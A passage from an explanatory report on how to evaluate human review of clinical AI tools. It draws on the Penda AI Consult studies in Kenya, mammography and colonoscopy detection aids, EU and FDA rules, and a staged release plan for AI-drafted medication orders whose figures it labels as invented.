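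None of this showed in the clinicians' own ratings. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians rated 31 per cent of the AI's responses and gave 99.5 per cent of those a thumbs-up. Use of the tool rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits over the same eight months. Yet in 62 per cent of the visits that the physicians later reviewed, clinicians asked for advice and then did not change the notes.

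### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. A green tick means the AI detected no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave their decision unchanged.

From 30 January to 18 April, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had the new version of AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it.

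In the first month, the reductions had been only 6 and 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. In response, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who used it little, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group.

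Penda had also made the software faster during that first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the reductions of 16 and 13 per cent clearly came from AI Consult combined with a campaign to get people to use it. An organisation that installs the software without the campaign should expect results closer to those of the first month.

Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died during the study whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts. Penda telephoned patients after eight days. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda got no answer for about 60 per cent of visits.

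### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

The trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier comparison ended. It randomised 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two physicians then judged each reported problem without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. Treatment failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

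Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 per cent) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so the adjusted estimate is about 23 per cent fewer failures with the tool.

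The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. Clinicians see different numbers of patients in different places, and randomising the clinicians left some clinics very unevenly divided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the analysed patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

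| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, the tool reduces failures by a quarter. In the combined figures, it appears to increase them because most patients with the tool attended clinic A, where treatment fails more often for everyone. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

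Agweyu and colleagues do not say why the direction changed, so this explanation is an inference from the number of patients at each clinic. The adjustment for individual clinicians may also have contributed, for instance if a few busy clinicians with the tool had many failures. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, as expected if this explanation is right, but they are not independent of one another because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

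The adjusted result was the trial's primary analysis and is the fairer comparison, but the evidence for an effect is weak when its direction depends on the adjustment. Readers of the news could easily have missed that dependence. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That decrease was in the adjusted odds, and the group with the tool had more failures before adjustment.

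### What the trial could not exclude

With AI Consult, there were an estimated 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients on average, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the trial's patients were typical, the tool's effect might be anywhere from preventing 5,200 failures a year to causing 400. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but the interval for the odds ratio includes a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure.

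The researchers attribute the imprecision partly to fewer failures than they had expected. But they had planned for a failure rate of 2 per cent in the control group, which is what occurred. The bigger problem was their assumption that AI Consult would halve that rate. The earlier comparison did not suggest so large an effect, although its results can hardly have been ready when they planned the trial. If failures fell by the same 13 per cent as treatment errors, from 2.0 to 1.74 per cent, the trial would need about 85,000 patients by the usual formula, or 128,000 with its own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave WEMU a similar figure of about 139,000.

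Serious harm was even rarer. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have reduced the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the discussion cautions against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. The researchers had not set a non-inferiority margin for safety, so they had no threshold for judging whether the tool was safe enough.

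Many clinicians in the trial's control group had probably already learned from AI Consult, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. All 16 clinics had used the first version, and in the earlier comparison, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused them. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal most of the damage from, say, undiagnosed high blood pressure.

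### Why better notes did not establish better health

The trial did confirm the earlier finding about notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes better with AI Consult. For treatment plans, the odds of a better rating were 1.71 times as high (interval 1.25 to 2.34).

An AI tool can improve clinicians' notes more than it improves care. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better recorded plan may partly be the AI's own text. The researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or a new diagnosis of high blood pressure, though the uncertainty intervals were wide. Spending is a better sign that clinicians changed what they did. Antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient with the tool,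 compared with 4 cents to run the model, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Even if a tool improves care, it may not prevent many treatment failures, because most errors do little damage within two weeks. In the comparison of 39,849 visits, AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 14 patients seen with it. Together with the 13 per cent reduction in these errors, this implies that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits where the tool wasn't used. In the trial, treatment failed for only 2 per cent of patients. The two studies used different definitions, but the gap is too large for most of these errors to have caused a failure.

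In the harm formula for the hospital pharmacist, every uncaught error had the same chance, *q*, of hurting someone. But in Kenya, a missing instruction to the patient and a dangerous drug could both count as treatment errors. Errors could fall by 13 per cent without any change in patients' health if AI Consult mostly prevents missing instructions, while harm could fall by much more than 13 per cent if it is especially good at preventing dangerous prescriptions. The average error rate could be the same in both cases, so a pilot should at least classify errors by how badly they could hurt someone.

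The physicians also disagreed often about what counted as an error. Agreement between two physicians who rated the same visit was 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over thousands of visits can still reveal a difference between groups, but a pilot with 50 visits and one rater would mostly measure that rater's opinions.

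### How clinicians responded to red alerts

For the trial, the six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, about 92 per cent in total. They rated 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6 per cent) and justified in the other 284. They had rated only 82 outputs as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice the physicians considered safe. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so many of the unjustified responses must have come from people who followed part of it. A tool that records whether the clinician changed something after an alert would have counted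 those responses as successes.

The 71.6 per cent figure may be too harsh on the clinicians, because the physicians saw only the record, and a clinician who had examined the patient may have had a good reason that they did not write down. But the result agrees with the review of the first version, in which clinicians ignored most of the beneficial advice. Both results suggest that how clinicians used AI Consult's advice limited its benefit more than the quality of the advice did.

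The trial provides little evidence of how well clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. With 42 unsafe outputs, a catch rate of 50 per cent would have a confidence interval of about 34 to 66 per cent. The physicians also reviewed only red alerts, so their sample cannot be used to determine how often AI Consult displayed a green tick over a serious error, or whether the tick made clinicians less careful.

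The coaching may explain part of the difference between the stages. The trial introduced no new incentives to use AI Consult. The median visit in the earlier comparison took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, according to Sofi. In the trial, it took 11 minutes in both groups. The studies may have measured time differently, but clinicians who are no longer watched and ranked might well spend less time on an alert.

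### Pilots and larger trials in childhood obesity

One tool is a small basis for conclusions about pilots in general. *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases* (Beets, Weaver and colleagues, 2020) covers 39 published pairs of studies on preventing or treating childhood obesity. Each pair consists of a pilot and a later, larger trial of the same or a similar programme. Most of the programmes tried to change what children ate or how much they moved. No comparable collection of human-in-the-loop studies exists.

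For each pair of pilot and larger trial, three reviewers looked for features of the pilot that might not carry over. In one pilot, a researcher trained in physical education taught the lessons, while ordinary teachers taught them in the later trial. Another programme lasted 4 weeks in its pilot and 17 in its trial. A third measured activity with pedometers in its pilot and with more accurate accelerometers in its trial. Beets and colleagues expressed each effect in standard deviations of the outcome to compare programmes that measured different things.

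Four features went with a marked loss of effect when the pilot had them and the larger trial did not. The last column translates each into a pilot of a pharmacist who approves medication orders drafted by an AI:

| Feature of the pilot | Loss of effect, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Equivalent in an oversight pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists delivered the programme | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.56) | The system's designers or the best pharmacists review the orders |
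| Extra support | 0.35 (0.05 to 0.64) | Researchers coach the reviewers or tell them each week what they missed |
| Short duration | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.50) | The pilot ends after two weeks, before approval becomes a habit |
| Different measurement | 0.36 (0.09 to 0.63) | The pilot counts obvious planted errors, and the later study counts genuine ones |

An effect of a third of a standard deviation would move a child from the middle of a group to above about 63 per cent of it, so losing that effect could make a useful programme useless.

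When the larger trial kept the pilot's specialist staff or extra support, the effect mostly persisted. In the eight pairs where specialists delivered the programme both times, the effect fell by an average of only 0.02 standard deviations. In the four pairs that kept the extra support, it fell by an average of 0.13, which could be due to chance. Coaching in a pilot is therefore a problem mainly if the organisation plans to stop it afterwards. Penda could treat its coaching as part of AI Consult, pay for it permanently, and test the two together.

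Well-funded pilots had these problems about as often as cheaper ones. Small pilots had them more often, probably because a research team can easily coach 5 teachers but not 500. Of the 13 pilots with extra support, 10 had at most 100 participants. This is another reason to distrust small studies, besides the tendency of their statistically significant results to exaggerate effects. A larger sample reduces that exaggeration, but it doesn't remove the effect of a researcher answering reviewers' questions as they work.

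These figures can't be applied directly to human review of AI. Beets and colleagues measured children's weight, diet and activity, and nobody knows how a third of a standard deviation in those would translate into points of a catch rate. An evaluator therefore can't correct a pilot's 90 per cent catch rate for coaching by subtracting a set amount. Some features of a pilot might even make its results too low. A short pilot, for example, could underestimate reviewers who would learn over several months where the AI tends to fail. The AI may also change between the pilot and the later study, whereas a lesson plan stays the same unless someone rewrites it.

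The results also have limits within their own field. The reviewers recorded 64 instances of the features in 39 pairs, so many pilots had more than one. Beets and colleagues tested each feature separately, so some of the same loss may appear in more than one row of the table, and the rows can't be added together. The measurement changed between pilot and trial in only four pairs. The researchers could not match most of the more than 700 published pilots they found to a larger trial, and programmes abandoned after a pilot may have behaved differently. The features do carry over as a list of things to check, since each has an obvious counterpart in a pilot of human review.

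### The sites that go first

Beets and colleagues offer almost no evidence on how a pilot's location affects its results, because they found no pair in which the kind of setting changed. The best evidence on this comes from *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, by the economist Hunt Allcott (2015). The company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101.

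The first 10 trials were large and randomised, so they avoided the usual weaknesses of a pilot. Their results were sound for the households they studied, but those households were not typical of the ones that came later. The suppliers that joined early tended to serve areas with more environmentally minded customers, who responded more strongly to the letters. Suppliers also began with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save.

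A hospital that volunteers to pilot an AI system probably has good digital records, managers who care about the project and enough staff to review outputs properly. Penda, for example, had used electronic records since 2017, and had raised clinicians' adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year through simple automated reminders and other quality work. A clinic without that history might benefit much less from AI Consult.

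Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool could help more in clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's high standards left little for it to improve. Site selection can make a result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so an evaluator cannot correct for it with a fixed discount. A more reliable approach is to choose pilot sites at random from the hospitals that would receive the system, including some that did not ask for it.

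### Detection aids in mammography

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) to help find breast cancer long before the current AI systems. The software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. In an influential early study, *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey studied 12,860 mammograms at a community breast centre. The radiologist read each one unaided, then looked at the software's marks and could change the decision. This raised the number of cancers found by 19.5 per cent, while the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent.

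*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) examined routine use of computer-aided detection (CAD) with records from 43 centres, 7 of which had introduced it. After its introduction, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2 per cent of women without cancer, down from 90.2 per cent, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found did not clearly increase. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Those who read both with and without it missed a larger share of cancers when they used it.

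The early study had compared each radiologist's reading with the software to the same radiologist's first reading without it. Radiologists who know they will get a second look may read less thoroughly the first time, and any cancer they miss for that reason and then find with the software counts in its favour. The design also forced radiologists to finish an unaided reading before seeing any marks, and a pilot that enforces this order can't predict what happens in clinics that don't. In a busy clinic, a radiologist might go straight to the marks and pay less attention to the rest of the image.

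Neither Fenton nor Lehman randomised anyone, so centres that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't. But the two studies covered different years and hundreds of thousands of women, and neither found the increase in detection that the early study had suggested.

### Detection aids in colonoscopy

The evidence on AI in colonoscopy is harder to interpret, because the trials are stronger and the studies of daily use are weaker. Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In one, of 685 patients, doctors using the AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent for doctors without it. In the other, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent.

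No effect that large appeared in the Polish and Norwegian studies of doctors who used such systems in their clinics, although the less experienced Norwegian doctors did find more growths with the AI. These studies compared different periods instead of randomising patients within the same weeks, as a trial would, so they do not prove that the AI had stopped working.

The studies also counted growths of different sizes. Much of the larger gain that Sánchez reports came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, which doctors found in 33.7 per cent of patients with the AI and 26.5 per cent without it. The Norwegian researchers counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so they would have missed most of any similar improvement in finding these small adenomas.

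If an AI mainly helps doctors find the smallest growths, a study that counts every growth will make it look better than a study that counts only dangerous ones. To compare daily use with the trials properly, a hospital would have to switch the AI on and off at random on ordinary working days and count growths of the same sizes as the trials did.

### Early results that held

Some early results held up later. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the interim finding that AI-supported reading did not reduce cancer detection held in the full trial, although about three-quarters of the women were in both analyses. In Thailand, the eye-screening AI remained accurate in live clinics. AI Consult improved clinicians' notes both in the comparison with coaching and in the randomised trial that followed.

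In all three cases, the later study measured much the same thing as the earlier one. MASAI counted cancers both times, the Thai studies compared the AI's readings with those of specialists, and physicians in Kenya rated notes. None of the early results measured harm. The Kenyan researchers later examined whether patients were better off. They could not infer this from the improvement in the notes, and nearly 10,000 patients were too few to determine it.

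## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

An organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI system will rarely have a trial as large as the AI Consult trial. It usually has to combine smaller studies, each measuring one step between an AI error and an injury, and decide in advance which results would stop the release. European and American rules leave most of these choices to the organisation.

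### What the rules require

Neither the EU AI Act's provisions on oversight, testing and monitoring nor the FDA's policy on AI devices requires proof that human review reduces harm. Article 14 of the Act comes closest. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

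Article 14 sets no catch rate and does not mention a comparison with the AI alone. A provider might therefore rely on an override button, a warning about automation bias and a training manual, although a court could read more into the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many orders each pharmacist must check per hour. The Act does require organisations that use a system to give overseers training, authority and support.

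The EU postponed these duties in 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys.

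Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test Annex III systems in real conditions before selling them. The version adopted in 2024, with a starting date of 2 August 2026, requires an approved testing plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. These conditions protect participants, but the article does not require a test to reach any particular result.

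Under Article 72, providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that this monitoring became compulsory on 2 August 2026 for AI in some Annex I products. If so, providers must monitor the AI in those products for two years before the human oversight requirement applies.

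In the United States, the FDA regulates AI devices over their whole lifetime. Fosset and colleagues describe a policy under which the FDA expects continuous monitoring after sale and lets a manufacturer agree a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance how it may update a model. The plan covers changes to the device but not to staffing, and a hospital that halves its number of pharmacists may weaken the safeguard as much as a bad update would. The FDA's human factors validation tests whether people make errors in using the device, but does not estimate how often they catch the AI's errors.

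Organisations also set most of their own pass marks. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they include expectations for testing and oversight but largely leave measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The AI Act requires providers to choose suitable metrics and thresholds before they test, so a provider could choose catch rate as a metric. In one UK framework, the illustrative threshold is that more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs are judged acceptable. If a hospital applied that threshold to medication orders, a system could pass with nearly 200 unacceptable drafts in every 1,000 before pharmacist review.

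### Two frameworks for validating review

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating a system's risk before considering any controls, then testing human review as one of those controls. Organisations often instead rate a system as low-risk because a person checks its work. The framework is for AI agents in drug development, and most of the people who wrote it work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or NVIDIA.

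VITAL scores an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiplies the score by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its reasoning is to inspect and how directly it affects patients. An AI that drafts medication orders might score 5 for recommendations on which a person decides, with factors of 1.25, 1.25 and 3:

5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 3 = 23.4

That falls in the "very high" category (20 to 35). If a software fault could send drafts straight to the pharmacy, the autonomy score would rise to 7, and VITAL would classify the system as "critical". The reviewer still affects the rating somewhat, because a score of 5 assumes that a person decides.

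The framework treats oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the consequence. In one example, an agent ranks hospitals for a clinical trial but loses the data on their current capacity. A reviewer who sees only the final ranking can reject it if it looks implausible, but can't see that the capacity data is missing. An evaluator who follows VITAL would deliberately create such omissions and check whether reviewers can detect them.

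Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers are illustrative. With a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four example systems dropped a category. They plan to test VITAL on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months, and may measure how well validators agree, how long they take and how many known types of failure they find. They do not plan to measure harm to patients.

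Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene at three levels, but no procedure for measuring whether oversight reduces harm. In a hospital, for example, a pharmacist might correct a single order, an engineer might track errors over several weeks, and a compliance officer might suspend the system. When the researchers applied the template to a hiring system, they found two overseers could each leave a problem to the other. Filling in the template can expose that kind of weakness before the first case, but it can't show how often the overseers would catch an error.

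### A staged plan for medication orders

The example of the hospital with AI-drafted orders shows how to turn these ideas into a plan. All the figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own limits. The hospital defines harm as any injury within 30 days that results from a wrong drug or dose. It compares the AI with the existing arrangement, in which doctors write orders and a pharmacist approves them. Under that arrangement, 2 patients are harmed per 10,000 orders, and the hospital will adopt the AI only if it can keep that rate below 1 per 10,000.

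With 2 per cent of drafts wrong and 90 per cent of errors caught, harm from uncaught errors alone would reach this limit. The hospital therefore uses the harm formula to set stricter limits: at most 1 per cent of drafts wrong, at least 90 per cent of errors caught, and at most 0.4 per cent of correct drafts wrongly changed. As before, it assumes that 1 in 20 uncaught errors and 1 in 100 wrong changes harm a patient. At these limits, the new arrangement would cause 0.9 harms per 10,000 orders.

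Before collecting any data, the hospital writes down which results would make it continue or stop. If a result meets neither condition, it collects more cases or fixes the problem and repeats the stage.

| Stage | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Define harm | Two doctors' agreement is at least 0.6 | Agreement is below 0.4 |
| Silent trial | Upper end of the interval for AI errors is at most 1% | Lower end is above 1% |
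| Planted errors | Lower end for the catch rate is at least 90%, and upper end for wrong overrides is at most 0.4% | Upper end for the catch rate is below 90%, or lower end for wrong overrides is above 0.4% |
| Small live study (2,000 orders) | At most 2 errors get past the pharmacist | 6 or more get past |
| Randomised review (30,000 orders) | Lower end for the catch rate with one pharmacist is still at least 90% | Seven patients come to harm |
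| Release in steps (170,000 orders) | At most 10 patients come to harm | Four come to harm in the first 10,000 orders, or 11 at any time |

Two doctors separately judge whether harm occurred in each of 100 past cases, and the hospital measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians who rated treatment errors in Kenya agreed at 0.22, which would be too low to pass. With a score that low, the hospital would have to write a clearer definition of harm before it could start counting harms.

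**Silent trial.** Independent pharmacists check 10,000 hidden drafts and find 200 errors, or 2 per cent (interval 1.7 to 2.3), so the hospital's own rule requires it to stop. But 144 of the errors are in the 2,000 drafts for children or for intravenous drugs, and the other 8,000 drafts contain only 56, or 0.7 per cent. The hospital starts again without children's orders and intravenous drugs. It chose this narrower use after seeing the results, so it needs new data. It finds 35 errors in another 5,000 drafts, and the upper end of the interval is 0.97 per cent, just under the limit.

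**Planted errors.** The silent trials produced 91 real mistakes of the kind the AI would make in its narrower role. Thirty pharmacists each review 400 drafts on a copy of the system, and 20 of each pharmacist's drafts contain one of these mistakes. They catch 564 of the 600 planted mistakes, or 94 per cent. If 5 per cent of the variation lies between pharmacists, the 600 results give as much information as about 308 independent results, and the interval is 91 to 96 per cent. The pharmacists also wrongly change 23 of the 11,400 correct drafts, or 0.2 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent before allowing for clustering. Both results meet the hospital's limits.

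Combining these figures gives a predicted rate of about 0.4 harms per 10,000 orders. The prediction still depends on the assumed chances that an uncaught error or a wrong change injures a patient, and none of the studies so far has measured those chances.

In the small live study, two wards use the AI for 2,000 real orders. A second pharmacist checks each order before the drug leaves the pharmacy, so the hospital can count missed errors without letting them reach patients. If pharmacists catch only half of the errors in live work, about 7 will get past them, and the study has a 70 per cent chance of counting 6 or more. The study is much less useful for detecting small problems. A catch rate of 88 per cent, which is below the limit, would still pass about three times in four. The hospital mainly uses this stage to learn whether pharmacists have time to open the patient's record and what they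 do when the system is slow.

In a randomised review, one pharmacist approves every order and a second also checks a random half. If the first alone catches 94 per cent of errors and the two together catch 97 per cent, the hospital would need about 112,000 orders in each group to detect the difference from the AI's own mistakes. With planted errors, it needs only about 750 in each group, so it adds 1,500 to 30,000 real orders. It also follows up every patient. If harm occurred at the limit of 1 per 10,000 orders, the hospital would expect 3 injuries, with only about a 3 per cent chance of 7 or more.

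The hospital can also use the trial to judge whether a second pharmacist is worth paying for. With errors in 0.7 per cent of drafts, catching 3 more of every 100 errors prevents about one harm per 95,000 orders. At a minute per order, checking that many takes nearly 1,600 hours. The hospital might prevent more harm by spending that time on the intravenous drugs it left out.

### How many orders the release needs

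By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 30,000 harm-free orders to bound the harm rate at 1 in 10,000. But even at the predicted rate of 0.4 per 10,000, which is well below that limit, the hospital has only a 30 per cent chance of completing that many orders without a harm.

The hospital can instead allow for a few harms and collect more orders:

| Harms allowed | Orders needed | Chance of passing at 0.4 harms per 10,000 |
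|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 43% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 62% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 92% |

The hospital has to choose a row in advance. If it started with the first row and moved down after each failure, a dangerous arrangement would have four chances to pass. The hospital chooses the last row, which takes a little under six months at 1,000 suitable orders a day.

No small pilot could supply 170,000 orders, so the hospital collects them during the release. It starts with 10,000 orders on a few wards, continues with 30,000 on a third of the wards, and then extends to the remaining wards. If the harm rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of four harms in the first 10,000 orders would be about 2 per cent, so a fourth harm is good reason to stop. Unlike declaring success early, stopping early for harm does not make it easier for a bad arrangement to pass.

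A rate below 1 in 10,000 would improve on the old rate of 2 in 10,000, but another change at the hospital, rather than the AI, may have caused the improvement. If wards switch to the new arrangement on randomly chosen dates, the hospital can compare it with the old one over the same months. To detect a fall from 2 to 0.4 in 10,000, it would need at least 73,500 orders under each arrangement, and more to allow for clustering by ward.

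### What safe operation can justify

Releasing a system in steps assumes that a good record so far makes the next step safer to take. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini examined this reasoning for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022). They found it largely sound under the right conditions and worked out how much confidence a record can support.

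A simplified version of the argument applies to an event that should practically never happen, such as a fatal overdose. Suppose the pharmacy's software blocks extreme doses, and the hospital is 90 per cent confident that this makes a fatal overdose practically impossible. The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that the block has a fault, which might cause deaths at any rate. Write *θ* for the hospital's confidence, and *y* for the chance that a faulty system would have got through all the orders so far without a death. After a record with no deaths, the chance that the same number of further orders will also cause none is

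[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*y*²] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*y*]

The record would almost certainly have exposed a severe fault, for which *y* is close to 0, while a very mild fault, for which *y* is close to 1, is unlikely to kill anyone in the next step. The risk is greatest between these extremes. With *θ* at 0.9, the chance of a death in the next step peaks at 2.6 per cent, when *y* is about 0.49. Before the hospital had any record, that chance could have been as high as 10 per cent.

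If the hospital next handles ten times as many orders as it has so far, instead of the same number, the worst-case chance of a death rises from 2.6 to about 7 per cent. This is a reason to expand gradually, keeping each step in proportion to the experience so far.

The hospital's initial confidence also matters, and it has to come from evidence outside the record, such as tests of the dose block. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance of a death in the next equal step could be 17 per cent. The formula gives no useful limit if the hospital has no initial confidence.

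The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the first wards volunteered because they had plenty of staff, their record is weak evidence about a ward that is short of pharmacists. Pharmacists may also check less carefully after months without a serious error. Finally, the hospital has to recognize when an error causes a death. If doctors attribute the death to the patient's illness, the record won't show the error.

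### Changes that reopen the question

After a change to the model, the staff or the workload, earlier results may no longer apply. The hospital can decide in advance which studies each change makes it repeat:

| Change | Studies to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or source of data | Silent trial of 5,000 drafts, then planted errors taken from the new mistakes |
| New ward or type of drug | Silent trial and small live study there |
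| More than a quarter of the pharmacists are new | Planted errors for the new staff |
| Orders per pharmacist rise by more than 20% | Planted errors at the new workload |

Even a small change to a prompt belongs on this list. Yorke set up the language model GPT-4o in eight slightly different ways and had each version sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels from different versions. In the hospital, a new prompt could likewise leave the AI's error rate at 0.7 per cent while producing mistakes that pharmacists find harder to spot.

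Changing the AI can also affect which outputs reach a reviewer. Yorke simulated a rule that sent any label with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the setup, the rule flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of the labels. Part of this range may come from how the software extracted the scores, but an organisation that reviews only uncertain outputs would have to check for the same problem after every update.

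Fosset and colleagues suggest that a hospital should continue monitoring, without a new trial, if a model's performance drifts within agreed limits and patients are unaffected. If the drift might affect patients, they recommend a trial that measures both the corrected model's performance and patients' outcomes. After a major failure or a change in how doctors define the disease, they would pause the system until a full trial shows that it works.

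In their example, a sepsis model becomes less reliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off its alerts for that group, corrects the model, runs it silently for seven days and then turns the alerts back on. For the hospital with AI-drafted orders, a seven-day silent run would produce about 7,000 drafts and 49 errors. That is enough to recheck the AI's error rate, but the run would not test whether pharmacists still catch the errors.

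A list of triggers can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Burugupalli and colleagues propose testing theirs by making changes to a system and asking assessors to apply VITAL before and after, without telling them which changes should matter. If the assessors demanded new validation after trivial changes, the list would waste effort, and staff might start to ignore it.

### Trials first or monitored release

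People who want outcome trials before release worry that a harmful system could become routine before anyone measures its effects. Computer-aided detection in mammography had an encouraging early study, but later research in clinics that had already bought it found no clear benefit. Once every clinic uses a system, researchers have no comparison group, and staff may have lost some of their ability to work without it. Fosset and colleagues would require trials first for novel or high-risk models, and would allow release with monitoring alone only for stable, low-risk models that have already performed well elsewhere.

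Others answer that waiting also leads to deaths. If the central estimate from the Kenyan trial is right, withholding AI Consult from Penda's clinics for a year would lead to about 2,000 more treatment failures. But the trial could not rule out that AI Consult slightly increases failures, so this argument is only as strong as the evidence that the system helps.

Another objection is that models change faster than trials finish. This matters less when a trial can add new model versions as it runs, or when it compares two forms of review.

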